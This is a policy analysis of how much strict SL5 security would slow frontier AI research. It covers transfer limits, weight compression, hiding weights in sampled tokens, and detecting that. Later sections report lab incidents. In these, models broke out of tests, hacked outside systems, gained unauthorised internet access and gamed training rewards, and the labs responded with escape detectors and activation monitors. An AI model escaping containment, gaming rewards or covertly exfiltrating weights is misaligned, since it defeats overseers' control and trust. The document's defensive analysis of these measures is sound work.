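Developers may want to spread a training run over several data centres when no single site has enough power or chips. In conventional training, the chips combine their results after each of many thousands of steps, and the updates they exchange can be about as large as the model. If a courier carried the updates between sites once a day, a 90-day run would allow only 90 exchanges.

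Delay is a bigger problem than capacity. A courier who carries 10 terabytes a day moves an average of 116 megabytes a second, a respectable speed for a network connection. But the sites would have to work separately between deliveries, which conventional training doesn't allow. The Task Force says that training across several sites may be infeasible under this rule, or may need very different methods. Its one example of such a method, which it calls speculative, is reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) with sites exchanging updates by physical delivery once a day.

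A strict security mandate could force labs to fit their largest training runs into one facility. A lab with three equal sites would then have a third of its computing power available for its largest run. It could still use the other two sites for smaller experiments, so its total research capacity would fall by much less than two thirds. A lab that had already concentrated its chips on one campus would lose little. The same mandate could therefore slow some American labs far more than others.

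The Task Force lists this conflict as an open question. It doesn't know whether a long-distance network connection can be secured against the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in a row. If such a connection can be secured, labs might be able to train across sites much as they do now. If not, the Task Force wants to hear of creative ways to train with physical deliveries.

### What a transfer limit would allow

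A transfer limit relies on a model's weights being much larger than its answers. Hardware at the edge of the enclave restricts how quickly data can leave, so even an undetected thief would need a long time to copy the weights. At least one lab already limits outbound traffic, and experts disagree about how much a strict limit would hinder research.

The Task Force has not chosen a figure for the limit. As an illustration, a limit of about 1.9 megabytes a second would mean that a thief needed 60 days to move a 10-terabyte model file out of an enclave. The enclave could still send out roughly 480,000 tokens of text a second, at four bytes per token, so people reading the model's answers would hardly notice the limit. But a lab with a good reason to copy the model to another site would also need 60 days, compared with 13 minutes over an ordinary connection of 100 gigabits a second.

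This calculation assumes the thief takes the file at its full size. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that attackers could shrink weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss. Normal users need a compressed model to run quickly, but a thief can accept slow, awkward unpacking, which allows much stronger compression. A limit based on the full file size would then be far too high.

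| Compression | Time to steal 10 TB at 1.9 MB a second | Limit that would make theft take 60 days | Text allowed under the new limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 days | 1.9 MB a second | 480,000 tokens a second |
| 16 times | 3.8 days | 0.12 MB a second | 30,000 tokens a second |
| 100 times | 14 hours | 0.019 MB a second | 4,800 tokens a second |

The tightest limit in the table, 4,800 tokens a second, is far more than a person can read, but it could be too little for the automated lab that the Task Force has in mind. If each AI agent wrote 100 tokens a second and all of its text had to leave the enclave, that limit would support only 48 agents, while the loosest would support 4,800.

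A lab could avoid some of this by sending less text out of the enclave. The draft standard suggests removing the long reasoning that a model writes before its answer, or combining many results into a summary. The protected model could also write short plans for experiments, which less capable models outside the enclave would carry out.

Compression also helps the defender. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that ordinary text is generally easier to compress than weights, so a lab could compress its outputs and set a tighter limit on outgoing data for the same amount of text. It also proposes a layered system in which a less capable model writes the full response and sends the protected model only short questions, which it answers in very few bits. However, researchers would deal mostly with the weaker model and might get worse answers.

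Some research data is too large for any of these methods. If a model had 100 layers and each produced 10,000 numbers for every token processed, a full record of its internal activity would take up two megabytes per token, at two bytes per number. The loosest limit in the table would let out less than one token's worth of this data per second. Researchers who study the internals of a protected model would have to do most of their analysis in the enclave, where they couldn't code interactively.

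### Designs that would slow researchers less

The most promising way to reduce the slowdown is to give people direct access to the weights only when they need it. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, recommends that staff use the weights through security-vetted interfaces that limit the transfer rate. A researcher could send a request, such as a set of questions for the model, and get back the results without handling the file. Nevo would keep air-gapped access for people who need to work with sensitive material more freely.

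The Task Force's design also allows quick experiments outside the enclaves. On the rest of the internal network, models could write and run code without full human review, as long as the code ran in a confined environment with few privileges. Researchers could test ideas there on smaller, less sensitive models before applying them to a protected one. They would still work behind the air gap and in a Red Zone, but they would not have to wait for code to be signed.

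The amount saved depends on how much work remains in the enclaves. Suppose that enclave work takes twice as long as it does today and other work takes the same time. If 30% of a project's time used to go to tasks that must now happen in an enclave, the project would take 1.3 times as long and research speed would fall by 23%. If the share was 5%, the loss would be about 5%. To keep the slowdown to 10%, the share could be no higher than about 11%. Good interfaces could therefore reduce the slowdown substantially by letting researchers do more work outside the enclaves, even if work inside them got no faster.

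#### Protection built into the hardware

Confidential computing encrypts data in memory and processes it in a protected part of a chip, so someone who controls the rest of the computer can't read it. The chip can also prove to an outside party that it is genuine and running approved software. Researchers could use a model much as before, with less need to trust the people who maintain the machines.

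Current products don't provide everything SL5 requires. The Task Force notes that some protections on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the computer's main processor, and that chip makers generally leave physical attacks out of the threats they design against. *AI Security Priorities* adds that most confidential computing projects deal with running finished models, while methods for training them securely are less developed. Debugging could also become harder, since protections against theft may block the lab's own monitoring tools.

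*AI Security Priorities* also proposes a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the calculations that involve them. It would offer only a few functions, mainly running the model. The target is a performance loss of less than 10%, which would make the model slightly slower or more expensive to use without changing how researchers work. But a device built to run a finished model would not help much with training one, and its restrictions would hinder people studying the model's internal workings. Several of the agenda's authors work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI labs and could benefit from the recommendations.

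#### Checking a model's answers

A lab that serves customers online can't put its model behind an air gap. If thieves took over a server that runs the model, they could hide pieces of the weights in its answers. A language model chooses each token partly at random, so the thieves could pick plausible tokens that secretly encode the weights, and the text would still look normal.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking a random sample of a model's answers on a separate, trusted server. The lab records the random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. The trusted server repeats the calculation with the same seed and compares its tokens with those that were sent. Rounding errors can cause small differences, but larger ones are suspicious.

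Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. On one of the largest, it reduced the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5% of the traffic, so a theft that would otherwise take about a day would take more than 200 days. They describe the added overhead for the provider as minimal, and researchers using the model wouldn't notice the check. The guarantee holds only if the thief has no other way to get the weights out, can't tamper with the checking server or the records, and can't predict which answers the lab will check.

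Later tests showed that a working alarm is harder to build. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested the earlier method with a rule that raised an alarm at the first token classed as dangerous. The rule gave a false alarm on nearly every stream of harmless answers and missed every attack by a thief who didn't know the random seed. Rinberg and colleagues had not specified this rule, since they left the lab to decide how to combine evidence from many tokens.

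Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues developed a detection method that builds up evidence over many answers. In tests, it detected every attack by a thief who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. When the thief knew the seed, some attacks that sent only a few hundredths of a bit per token were still undetected after 250 answers.

At the loosest limit in the table, a hidden channel of 0.03 bits per token would carry about 1.8 kilobytes a second. Stealing the full 10 terabytes would take about 176 years, or nearly two years if the thief first compressed the weights 100-fold. This limit would protect weights well but algorithmic secrets poorly, because the same channel could carry a page of research notes in a couple of seconds.

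The new method also has to be recalibrated when the model, the software that runs it or the typical questions change. This may happen only occasionally for a stable product, but these things change all the time in a research lab, so the security team would have more work and might sometimes delay a new experiment while it recalibrated the alarm.

### Preparing early and switching on later

The break-even model includes only the ongoing slowdown, which starts when researchers have to work with screened data, signed code, escorts and transfer limits. It leaves out shielded rooms, encryption devices and secure chips, which are one-off costs that a lab pays earlier.

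Nevo bases his proposal for a national SL5 "sprint" on the same distinction. He wants the US government to help develop the technology and facilities so that labs or government agencies could adopt SL5 quickly if it became necessary. He argues that having the option does not in itself slow AI progress. The government could later require labs to use it, pay them to do so, or leave the choice to them.

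His plan begins with a feasibility study and small pilot facilities that could run models but not do their main training. The pilots would test the designs before full-scale construction, and could house a model in an emergency if it turned out after training to be strategically important. But by then a thief might already have copied it from the less secure site where the lab trained it. Full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and operate them in partnership with industry, as it does with the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

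*AI Security Priorities* estimates that labs could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years through private investment, but that SL5 would take at least five years and need active government support. Counting from early 2026, labs would reach SL5 in 2031 at the earliest. The Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029, though only for labs to be able to switch SL5 on within six months. That difference in goals explains a small part of the gap.

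Chips are one reason for the long schedule. Manufacturers have to include security features before they finalise a chip's design, so a lab that asks for them afterwards must wait for a later generation. According to *AI Security Priorities*, leading firms estimate that tamper resistance against the most capable states would take 18 months to four years to develop, and a complete secure weight module would probably take several years. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the Task Force, thinks that without a special effort, labs will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

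Nevo's claim that the option is harmless to research is mostly right, but some measures can't wait until the lab switches over. Vetting hundreds of researchers takes time, so a lab that wants to be ready within six months would have to vet many of them in advance and keep their checks up to date. It would also have to make sure their research software works with the signing system. Both would place some burden on staff while the lab was still officially working under its old rules.

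The switch itself could delay research substantially. If a lab worked at half speed for the full six months, it would lose three months of progress, more than the 2.4 months it would lose to a 10% slowdown lasting two years. If earlier practice reduced the disruption to two months at half speed, the lab would lose one month. A lab could rehearse with one research team at a time, and would learn how long approvals and data screening take, which nobody can tell from the draft.

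## What experts and AGI scenarios assume about the slowdown

As far as the public knows, no lab has worked under SL5, so predictions of how much it would slow research come from expert opinion and from scenarios about the arrival of AGI. The scenario writers had to assume a slowdown of some size to tell their stories.

### Where the experts disagreed

RAND's 2024 study lists 32 interviewees in its methodology chapter but mentions 31 in its conclusion. Eight of the 32 were senior security staff at frontier labs, six were other senior staff there, and four were independent experts who had previously worked at such labs. The other 14 were six government information security specialists, six people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. Most of the interviewees therefore had experience working at a frontier lab, but nearly half still worked for companies that would have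 to follow the restrictions. The study doesn't break down opinions by group.

RAND concluded that SL4 requires "significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience, and efficiency" than the levels below it. An SL4 lab has to remove ways into its systems until few enough remain for people to check thoroughly, often by hand. This may remove tools and connections that researchers were using.

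The upper levels also give security priority over research when the two conflict. At SL4, the lab puts preventing leaks ahead of its other goals, and its security team doesn't have to give way to other departments. At SL5, engineers may not plug an outside device into the isolated network to find a fault, even if an important service has stopped working.

RAND described these compromises without putting a percentage on the loss. The most controversial SL4 and SL5 measures were those that the experts expected to do the most harm to productivity, collaboration and culture. Estimates of that harm varied widely, as did opinions on whether a lab needed the measures at all. Experts had no reason to support security beyond SL3 if they believed that SL3 would stop every attacker, or that nothing would stop a top-priority state operation. Some of the opposition to these measures may therefore be weak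 evidence of how much they slow research.

One of the sharpest disagreements among interviewees was over how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls drastically, for example to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND thought restricted interfaces could ease the conflict considerably, because a lab could then cut the number of people with access to the weights without cutting the number doing research nearly as much.

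The interviewees also argued heatedly about transfer limits. Some thought the limits would be extremely useful and wouldn't seriously obstruct normal work, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and would severely harm legitimate use. The two sides may have been thinking of different kinds of work, for example reading a model's answers versus exporting data on its internal activity.

The experts overwhelmingly agreed that sound basic security infrastructure and confidential computing are important. Neither should require researchers to change their habits much. The security levels mostly cover research with large trained models, such as fine-tuning them, so research on smaller models should slow down less.

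### Two workshop polls

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe it as their best guess at the time, and they drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. *Security Forecast* (Romeo Dean, 2025), a supplement that explains the scenario's security assumptions, reports polls from two AI security workshops.

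At the first workshop, in Berkeley in November 2024, 27 of the 30 participants answered.

| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state will most likely steal frontier weights from a US company before 2030 | 21 (78%) | 4 (15%) | 2 (7%) |
| No company will succeed in reaching SL5 for its weights unless the law requires or strongly rewards it and the US government helps | 17 (63%) | 5 (19%) | 5 (19%) |
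| If AI security became the government's top defence priority, with over $100 billion to spend, a whole frontier lab could reach SL5 in under six months | 6 (22%) | 6 (22%) | 15 (56%) |

Most participants agreed with the second statement, which gives some support for a mandate, but the statement combines legal pressure with government help. Participants could have agreed because they thought SL5 would slow a company down, cost too much, or require skills that only intelligence agencies have. The third statement is also hard to interpret, because someone who expected SL5 to take seven months and someone who expected ten years would both disagree with it. None of the statements was about research speed. People who attend an AI security workshop also probably worry about theft more than most.

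The second poll, held online in January 2025, had only ten participants. They saw a 33% chance that the US government would urgently raise security to SL5 within six months of discovering that China had stolen a model with very strong hacking skills. They saw about a 42% chance that OpenAI's planned Stargate computing cluster, or one of similar size, would meet SL5 before 2028.

From these answers, Dean estimated that a top-priority government effort would take about 12 months to get from level 3 to level 5. Neither poll had asked about 12 months, and he raised the Stargate figure because AI advances quickly in the scenario and the government gets involved early. *AI Security Priorities* gives a much longer estimate of at least five years to reach level 5, and a summary of Ladish's talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* mentions five years of research and development.

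Part of the difference comes from the definition of level 5. RAND's SL5 attackers may spend years on an operation, while Dean requires a 95% chance of stopping them from stealing the weights in under two months. A lab could meet his definition, but not necessarily RAND's, by making the file take three months to copy. He also has separate levels for weights and algorithmic secrets. RAND later did the same, with five levels for secrets and a list of 44 ways to steal them.

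### A scenario in which security costs little

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that leads the American race. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that about 5% of its staff work on security in early 2026, but that the company has "mostly blocked" these employees from introducing policies that could slow research. So they treat the slowdown at this stage as serious enough to keep the company insecure.

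In the AI 2027 scenario, China steals OpenBrain's best model, Agent-2, in February 2027. The White House then adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team, and OpenBrain closes many of the high-bandwidth connections out of its data centres. Its next model takes up about 10 terabytes, so a similar theft would take more than three months. AI 2027 expects this change to slow progress relatively little, but doesn't say which research activities had been using the connections.

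#### Closing the connections

If stealing 10 terabytes would take three months, the limit on outgoing data is about 1.3 megabytes a second, which is tight but still allows a great deal of text through. Most of OpenBrain's research also no longer has to cross the boundary. In March 2027, *AI 2027* has 200,000 copies of Agent-3 writing code in the company's own data centres. If each wrote 100 tokens a second, sending out all of that text would take about 60 times the allowed bandwidth. Because the agents work next to the weights, they can test one another's code there and send people only the results. A small slowdown is therefore plausible for a highly automated lab, but human researchers in an office would need many more results to cross the boundary.

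The limit may protect less than AI 2027 assumes. The 16-fold to 100-fold compression that Brown and colleagues demonstrated would shorten a three-month theft to between 22 hours and six days. A thief who already had an earlier model might also need only the changes from later training, which could be much smaller than the whole file. OpenBrain would then have to tighten the limit, which would slow research further.

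In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's computing is also spread over several campuses, connected by fibre links so fast that the campuses work almost as one. Three huge data centres produce training data, and two others update the weights every day. Under the SL5 Task Force's ban on network links between enclaves, couriers could perhaps take each day's new weights to the three data-producing sites, but the two training sites could no longer work as one.

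The scattered data centres are one reason Dean expects China, which has moved much of its computing to a single zone, to reach security level 5 a few months before the United States. But he does not estimate how much research OpenBrain would lose by protecting or cutting the links between its sites.

#### Reducing the number of people with access

The largest changes for OpenBrain's staff are meant to protect its algorithmic secrets. Dean assumes that a thief could do serious damage with one kilobyte of the right text. In his scenario, the number of people with access to the most valuable recent secrets falls from 2,000 at the end of 2026 to 200 in August 2027 and 100 by December. A mandate that covered only weights would not require most of these cuts.

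In May 2027 of the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain's contract with the Department of Defense gives everyone who works on its models two months to get a security clearance. Some foreign staff, people with suspect political views and AI safety sympathisers lose their jobs or their access. The scenario calls the loss of staff "only somewhat costly" because the company has automated so much of its research.

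In AI 2027, removing every human researcher in June 2027 would slow OpenBrain's research by 50%. If 2,000 people contributed equally to that half, cutting their number to 200 would slow research by 45%. The scenario avoids such a large loss by assuming that the best researchers still add value, while most of the others no longer can and some do harm by micromanaging the AI agents.

By then AI has made OpenBrain's algorithmic progress ten times faster. Even if the company lost all its human researchers, it would progress five times as fast as people could without AI. In early 2026, AI makes progress only 1.5 times as fast and people still do most of the work, so cutting the research staff by nine tenths would have stopped much of that work.

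The slowdown therefore stays small because the scenario assumes that OpenBrain automates its research before it shuts out most of its staff. If a mandate came first, the same rules would slow research far more. The scenario's median forecast for when an AI can outdo the best human coders has since moved back by about 1.5 years, which would also delay the date at which strict access rules slow research only slightly.

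The cuts may not remove every spy either. Participants at the January workshop estimated a 51% chance that a US government project with 200 top researchers would contain at least one spy or coerced person, even if it selected its staff carefully. If each staff member had the same independent chance of being either, halving the staff would reduce the overall chance only to about 30%. In *AI 2027*, one spy gets through the security clearances, and the government catches the spy only by wiretapping employees. A lab might therefore have to accept both a smaller staff and close surveillance of everyone who remained.

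Dean argues carefully for several of the assumptions about theft and timing, and he links his 12-month estimate to the poll results. But his forecast doesn't estimate how much each level of security would slow OpenBrain's research. AI 2027 cites automation to support its assumption that losing staff would slow research only a little, but it mostly just asserts the same about closing connections.

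#### A rival that also works under strict security

China also secures its own project in the scenario. It fears American cyberattacks, so it moves its researchers to a guarded zone, cuts outside connections and restricts what each researcher may know. This differs from the break-even model, in which only the American lab slows down. If security slowed both countries by 10%, a six-month American lead would still be six months after two years.

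In August 2027 the Chinese company, DeepCent, works at half of OpenBrain's pace. *AI 2027* attributes this mainly to a shortage of chips, so it seems to assume that isolating DeepCent's researchers also slows them only a little. But an American legislator couldn't rely on China to restrict itself in the same way. By September OpenBrain's lead is only two months, and a 5% slowdown lasting a year would remove nearly a third of it if the rival kept working at full speed.

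Preventing sabotage is another reason for both sides to accept some slowdown. A table in Dean's forecast shows American cyberattacks slowing DeepCent by 40% by December 2027, and Chinese attacks slowing OpenBrain by 5%. These figures are estimates of the damage attackers do despite security, not of the slowdown caused by security. If security slowed a lab by 10% but prevented sabotage that would otherwise have slowed it by 5%, the net loss would be about 5%. The break-even model omits this benefit.

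### Why others expect a higher cost

Miles Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, treats the slowdown as a bigger concern than *AI 2027* does, although he also wants labs to protect their best models' weights. Brundage used to work on policy at OpenAI. He wrote the essay soon after the company released GPT-4.5, when he thought no leading company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor.

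He expects delay to be a bigger burden than spending on staff and equipment. If fewer employees can use the weights, some will find it harder to contribute. If a lab also restricts information about its models and algorithms, fewer people will look at each research problem. Staff already get annoyed when a company asks them to use a work phone, and he thinks stricter rules could drive some of them to a competitor or out of the country.

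Brundage thinks a security measure would be untenable if it slowed a company's research or product development by "say, 50%." The figure is illustrative, and he adds that most measures have a much smaller effect. Introducing every measure at once would be very disruptive, so companies tighten security gradually and do as much as they think they can manage. He doesn't expect this approach to be enough against the most capable states.

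Brundage disagrees with the scenario most strongly about clearances. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain can do without foreign researchers because AI does most of their work. Brundage thinks US labs can't require clearances for everyone because they depend on so many noncitizens. He argues that the cost of some extreme measures is "potentially infinite", since they might destroy the advantage they were supposed to protect. Both views could be right at different times, because the scenario describes a lab with hundreds of thousands of AIs doing research, while Brundage was writing about labs in which people still did most of it.

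A writer who tracks the labs' safety policies also expects SL5 to be a heavy burden on the labs, mainly because it would slow development. He admits he doesn't know the details and is passing on impressions from conversations with security specialists. Those specialists may share the views of the people RAND interviewed, so his agreement adds little evidence.

A former security professional gave the most pessimistic opinion, writing in an online discussion that security strong enough to stop a determined state, if it is possible at all, would basically shut the labs down. The commenter gave no calculation, but also described a pattern in which organisations ask for very strong protection, refuse the measures it requires, adopt a much weaker substitute and treat it as equivalent. If labs responded to a mandate this way, the law could slow research somewhat without stopping the thefts it was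 meant to prevent.

Brundage is more hopeful about protecting weights, because he thinks restricted interfaces can serve almost all uses of a model, even by researchers. A lab could also be strict with its most sensitive model and leave the others more convenient to use. He suspects that protecting most algorithmic secrets would be too burdensome. He therefore expects weights to be much less burdensome to protect than secrets, as *AI 2027* does.

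He also expects protecting weights to slow research less with practice. Single sign-on, which lets staff use one login for many services, made companies more secure and saved their employees time. Governments could pay for research on confidential computing and for shared software that lets staff use and fine-tune models without being able to take them. Some slowdown would probably remain, but he argues that nobody will know how small it can get until companies and governments try to reduce it.

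The people designing SL5 also aim to preserve productivity. The Institute for Security and Technology describes its task as reaching SL5 while keeping labs productive and the country competitive, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for "productivity-optimised" standards. A legislator can't tell from either phrase how much productivity a lab would keep.

### What the published percentages describe

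People can cite several numbers in the argument over mandates, but most of them don't measure how strict security affects research.

| Figure | Source | What it describes | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Aschenbrenner | Research speed lost to strict security | Illustration |
| 50% | Brundage | A slowdown that no company could accept | Illustration |
| 50% | *AI 2027* | Research speed lost if every human researcher left a highly automated lab | Scenario assumption |
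| 5% and 40% | Dean | Research speed that the American and Chinese projects lose to sabotage by the end of 2027 | Forecast |
| Under 10% | *AI Security Priorities* | Performance lost by running a model on a secure device | Design target |

None of these figures measures the slowdown, and only the first is meant to represent the effect of strict security as a whole. The average of Aschenbrenner's and Brundage's illustrations, 30%, is not an expert estimate.

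The gap between them matters a great deal in the break-even model. If a lab is 24 months ahead, its security is perfect, and a theft would cut its lead to one month, increasing a two-year slowdown from 10% to 50% would raise the break-even chance of theft from 10% to 52%. A lab with a six-month lead would lose all of it within a year at a 50% slowdown.

A more useful survey would ask people who have worked in labs how much each measure would slow particular kinds of research. It would ask about weights and secrets separately, and specify how much of the work AI already does. RAND's interviewees might still disagree, but their answers would show whether they disagree about the measures or are picturing different labs.

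## What security measures have cost AI labs so far

Labs have already adopted weaker versions of several measures in the SL5 draft, including transfer limits, two-person approval and cutting systems off from the internet. In their accounts from 2025 and 2026, labs report some of what these measures required in staff, time and computing power, but not the percentage by which security slowed research.

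### Anthropic's ASL-3 controls

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, when it released its model Claude Opus 4. It hadn't established that the model needed the standard, but it couldn't rule that out. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new controls, a few of which changed how staff worked.

An employee who needs access to the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. Company devices run only approved programs, and some changes to sensitive code need extra reviews.

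Anthropic also began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. It called these limits preliminary and expected to tighten them until copying the weights unnoticed would be very hard. To set the limits, its engineers had to find out what data was leaving and why, which also helped them detect intrusions. Neither the full document nor the shorter announcement, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, gives the permitted rate, so Anthropic's experience can't resolve the disagreement among RAND's interviewees about much tighter limits.

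Anthropic wrote that its rules for changing code improved security "without significantly reducing engineering velocity", and that it used Claude to help review routine changes so that staff stayed productive. It didn't comment on how the transfer limits or two-person approval affected speed. Anthropic gave no measurement to support its claim, and it had a reason to present the slowdown as small because it hoped other companies would adopt similar protections.

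At the time, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or closely related jobs, near the bottom of the 5% to 10% range the company had expected to need. If they had all done other work instead, the rest of the company would have had about 5.5% more people. Under AI Lab Watch's assumption about how staff productivity affects progress, that would have sped up research by less than 3%.

This is far below Ladish's guess that SL5 might take a third of a company's budget, but ASL-3 is a much easier standard to meet. It doesn't cover targeted attacks by states or insiders who can get access to the weights. Anthropic also still had exceptions and bypasses to remove, so some staff may not yet have felt the full burden.

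### Closed projects at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff were less content. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had started "tenting" its projects, so only people formally admitted to a project could see its work. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which summarizes that report, the rules kept teams' code, data and conversations separate. OpenAI had also introduced fingerprint scans, blocked internet connections by default and air-gapped parts of its systems.

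"It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing," one person told the newspaper, adding that OpenAI had since begun giving more people access to just what they needed. Some of the early trouble therefore came from crude permissions, which the company could improve while still keeping projects apart.

SiliconANGLE writes that tenting made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* also mentions frustrated teams and slower collaboration. Both articles are probably retelling the same newspaper's interviews with unnamed people, so they count as one piece of evidence. Neither gives a figure for the delay.

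Tenting mainly protects algorithmic secrets, which Brundage expected to be much more burdensome to protect than weights. OpenAI still developed o1, one of its main models of 2024, under these rules, but outsiders can't tell how much sooner a more open company would have finished it.

OpenAI reportedly hurried to tighten security after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a model in January 2025 that it had allegedly trained on ChatGPT's answers, a kind of copying called distillation. Tenting slowed work at OpenAI but gave it some protection against spies and leaks. It does little to prevent distillation, because the copier needs only the answers that any customer can get.

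### Anthropic's security push in spring 2026

The most relevant evidence on protecting weights comes from a company-wide effort that Anthropic's security team started in early April 2026. The effort took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) explains that the company's new model, Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's staff were also using so many AI agents, and adding infrastructure so quickly, that its older defences couldn't keep up.

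Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Both changes make theft by a foreign agency or a model harder.

About 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers left pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security. Product teams stopped work on most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

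If the 150 engineers were away for two to three months, they spent a combined 25 to 38 years of working time. They would otherwise have been building products, so their absence probably delayed sales more than research. The researchers' absence matters more for the lead, but Anthropic didn't say how many of them moved or for how long.

Anthropic was also repairing its training for other reasons. In February it threw away three days of reinforcement learning after seeing signs that Mythos was finding ways to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April it stopped all changes for about a month to its reinforcement learning environments, the sets of tasks on which models train. Staff found problems in more than 10% of the environments. A mandate to protect weights wouldn't require these repairs, but their effect on Anthropic's research output that spring would be hard to separate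 from the effect of the security push.

### The pauses in summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked the remaining jobs one by one.

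OpenAI announced on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Smaller training runs, other research and work on products continued during the pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), but was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

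OpenAI wrote that meeting the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". This is the plainest admission from a lab that security slows research, but OpenAI gave no figure. It also had some reason to stress the sacrifice, because it was trying to show a worried public that it took the incident seriously.

Some delays continued after the two weeks. The strictest rules applied to work on cyber models and on Astra, which OpenAI suspected of having critical hacking abilities and later classed at that level. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting to move to systems with stronger isolation.

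OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. One fear is that strict security will slow safety research more than other research, but a lab can evidently reduce that problem by choosing which work waits. Anthropic's safety testing was disrupted for a time. After its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, it paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused internal ones.

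Anthropic also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks while it built an automated detector for attempts to escape. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments remained paused until a person could review them or the detector was improved.

### The cost of watching the models

OpenAI's new monitoring system runs detectors on a model's internal activity at every token and refers suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computing power. OpenAI estimated the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models, and said it varies a great deal between jobs.

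The 20% figure is relative to the monitored work, so the monitors take up a smaller share of a lab's total computing power. If the monitored work took up half of the total, a lab with a fixed number of chips would have to cut all its work by about 9% to make room for the monitors. If it took up a tenth, the cut would be about 2%. OpenAI hasn't said how much of its computing power the monitored work uses, so the 20% figure can't be converted into a loss of research speed.

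False alarms also take up people's time. When the system raises its most urgent alert, OpenAI's safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that nothing is wrong. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

A lab might keep some of the monitors under SL5, because they check for data theft as well as other misconduct. But they are meant to watch the lab's own models, so a law aimed at outside thieves might not require them.

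### Further delays from September to December

OpenAI paused frontier model training again on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to a company statement quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Before resuming training, OpenAI cut its training systems off from the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI calls the new arrangement an "offline world" in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October. This is the measure most like the SL5 draft's air gap, and it remained in force after the pause. It applies to the environments in which models train and take tests, whereas the SL5 draft would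 also put the researchers' own terminals behind the gap.

OpenAI told the news site Axios in November that its stricter requirements might slow model releases, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026), a Hong Kong summary of the Axios report. A later release doesn't necessarily mean slower research, since a lab can use a model internally before releasing it.

A pause also doesn't guarantee a particular level of security. Agents that OpenAI used to test its defences found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI repaired before training resumed. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI said it had patched all of these weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood hadn't verified the repairs.

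On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay its latest model by at least six weeks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that chief executive Dario Amodei might extend the delay if safety and security hadn't improved enough by January. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) describes it as a delay to training, but the summary attached to Johnson's article calls it a delay to release, which could leave research largely unaffected.

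### The pauses in months of lead

The labs haven't said how much of their progress stopped during each pause, so this table shows how much of a lead they would have lost if all of it had stopped and, as an illustration, if half had.

| Pause | Length | Lead lost if all progress stopped | Lead lost if half stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, training of models for release, announced in August | 2 weeks | 0.5 months | 0.2 months |
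| OpenAI, most capable models, from 20 September | 11 days | 0.4 months | 0.2 months |
| Anthropic, higher-risk training environments, summer | "Several weeks" (4 assumed) | 0.9 months | 0.5 months |
| Anthropic, latest model, announced on 30 November | At least 6 weeks | 1.4 months | 0.7 months |

The table leaves out OpenAI's largest run because neither of its posts says when the hold began.

OpenAI's two pauses total 25 days, or about 0.8 months of lost work if everything stopped. That is a third of the 2.4 months lost to a 10% slowdown over two years. Anthropic's two delays total 2.3 months on the same assumption, but this is certainly an overestimate because the summer pause affected only some of its training.

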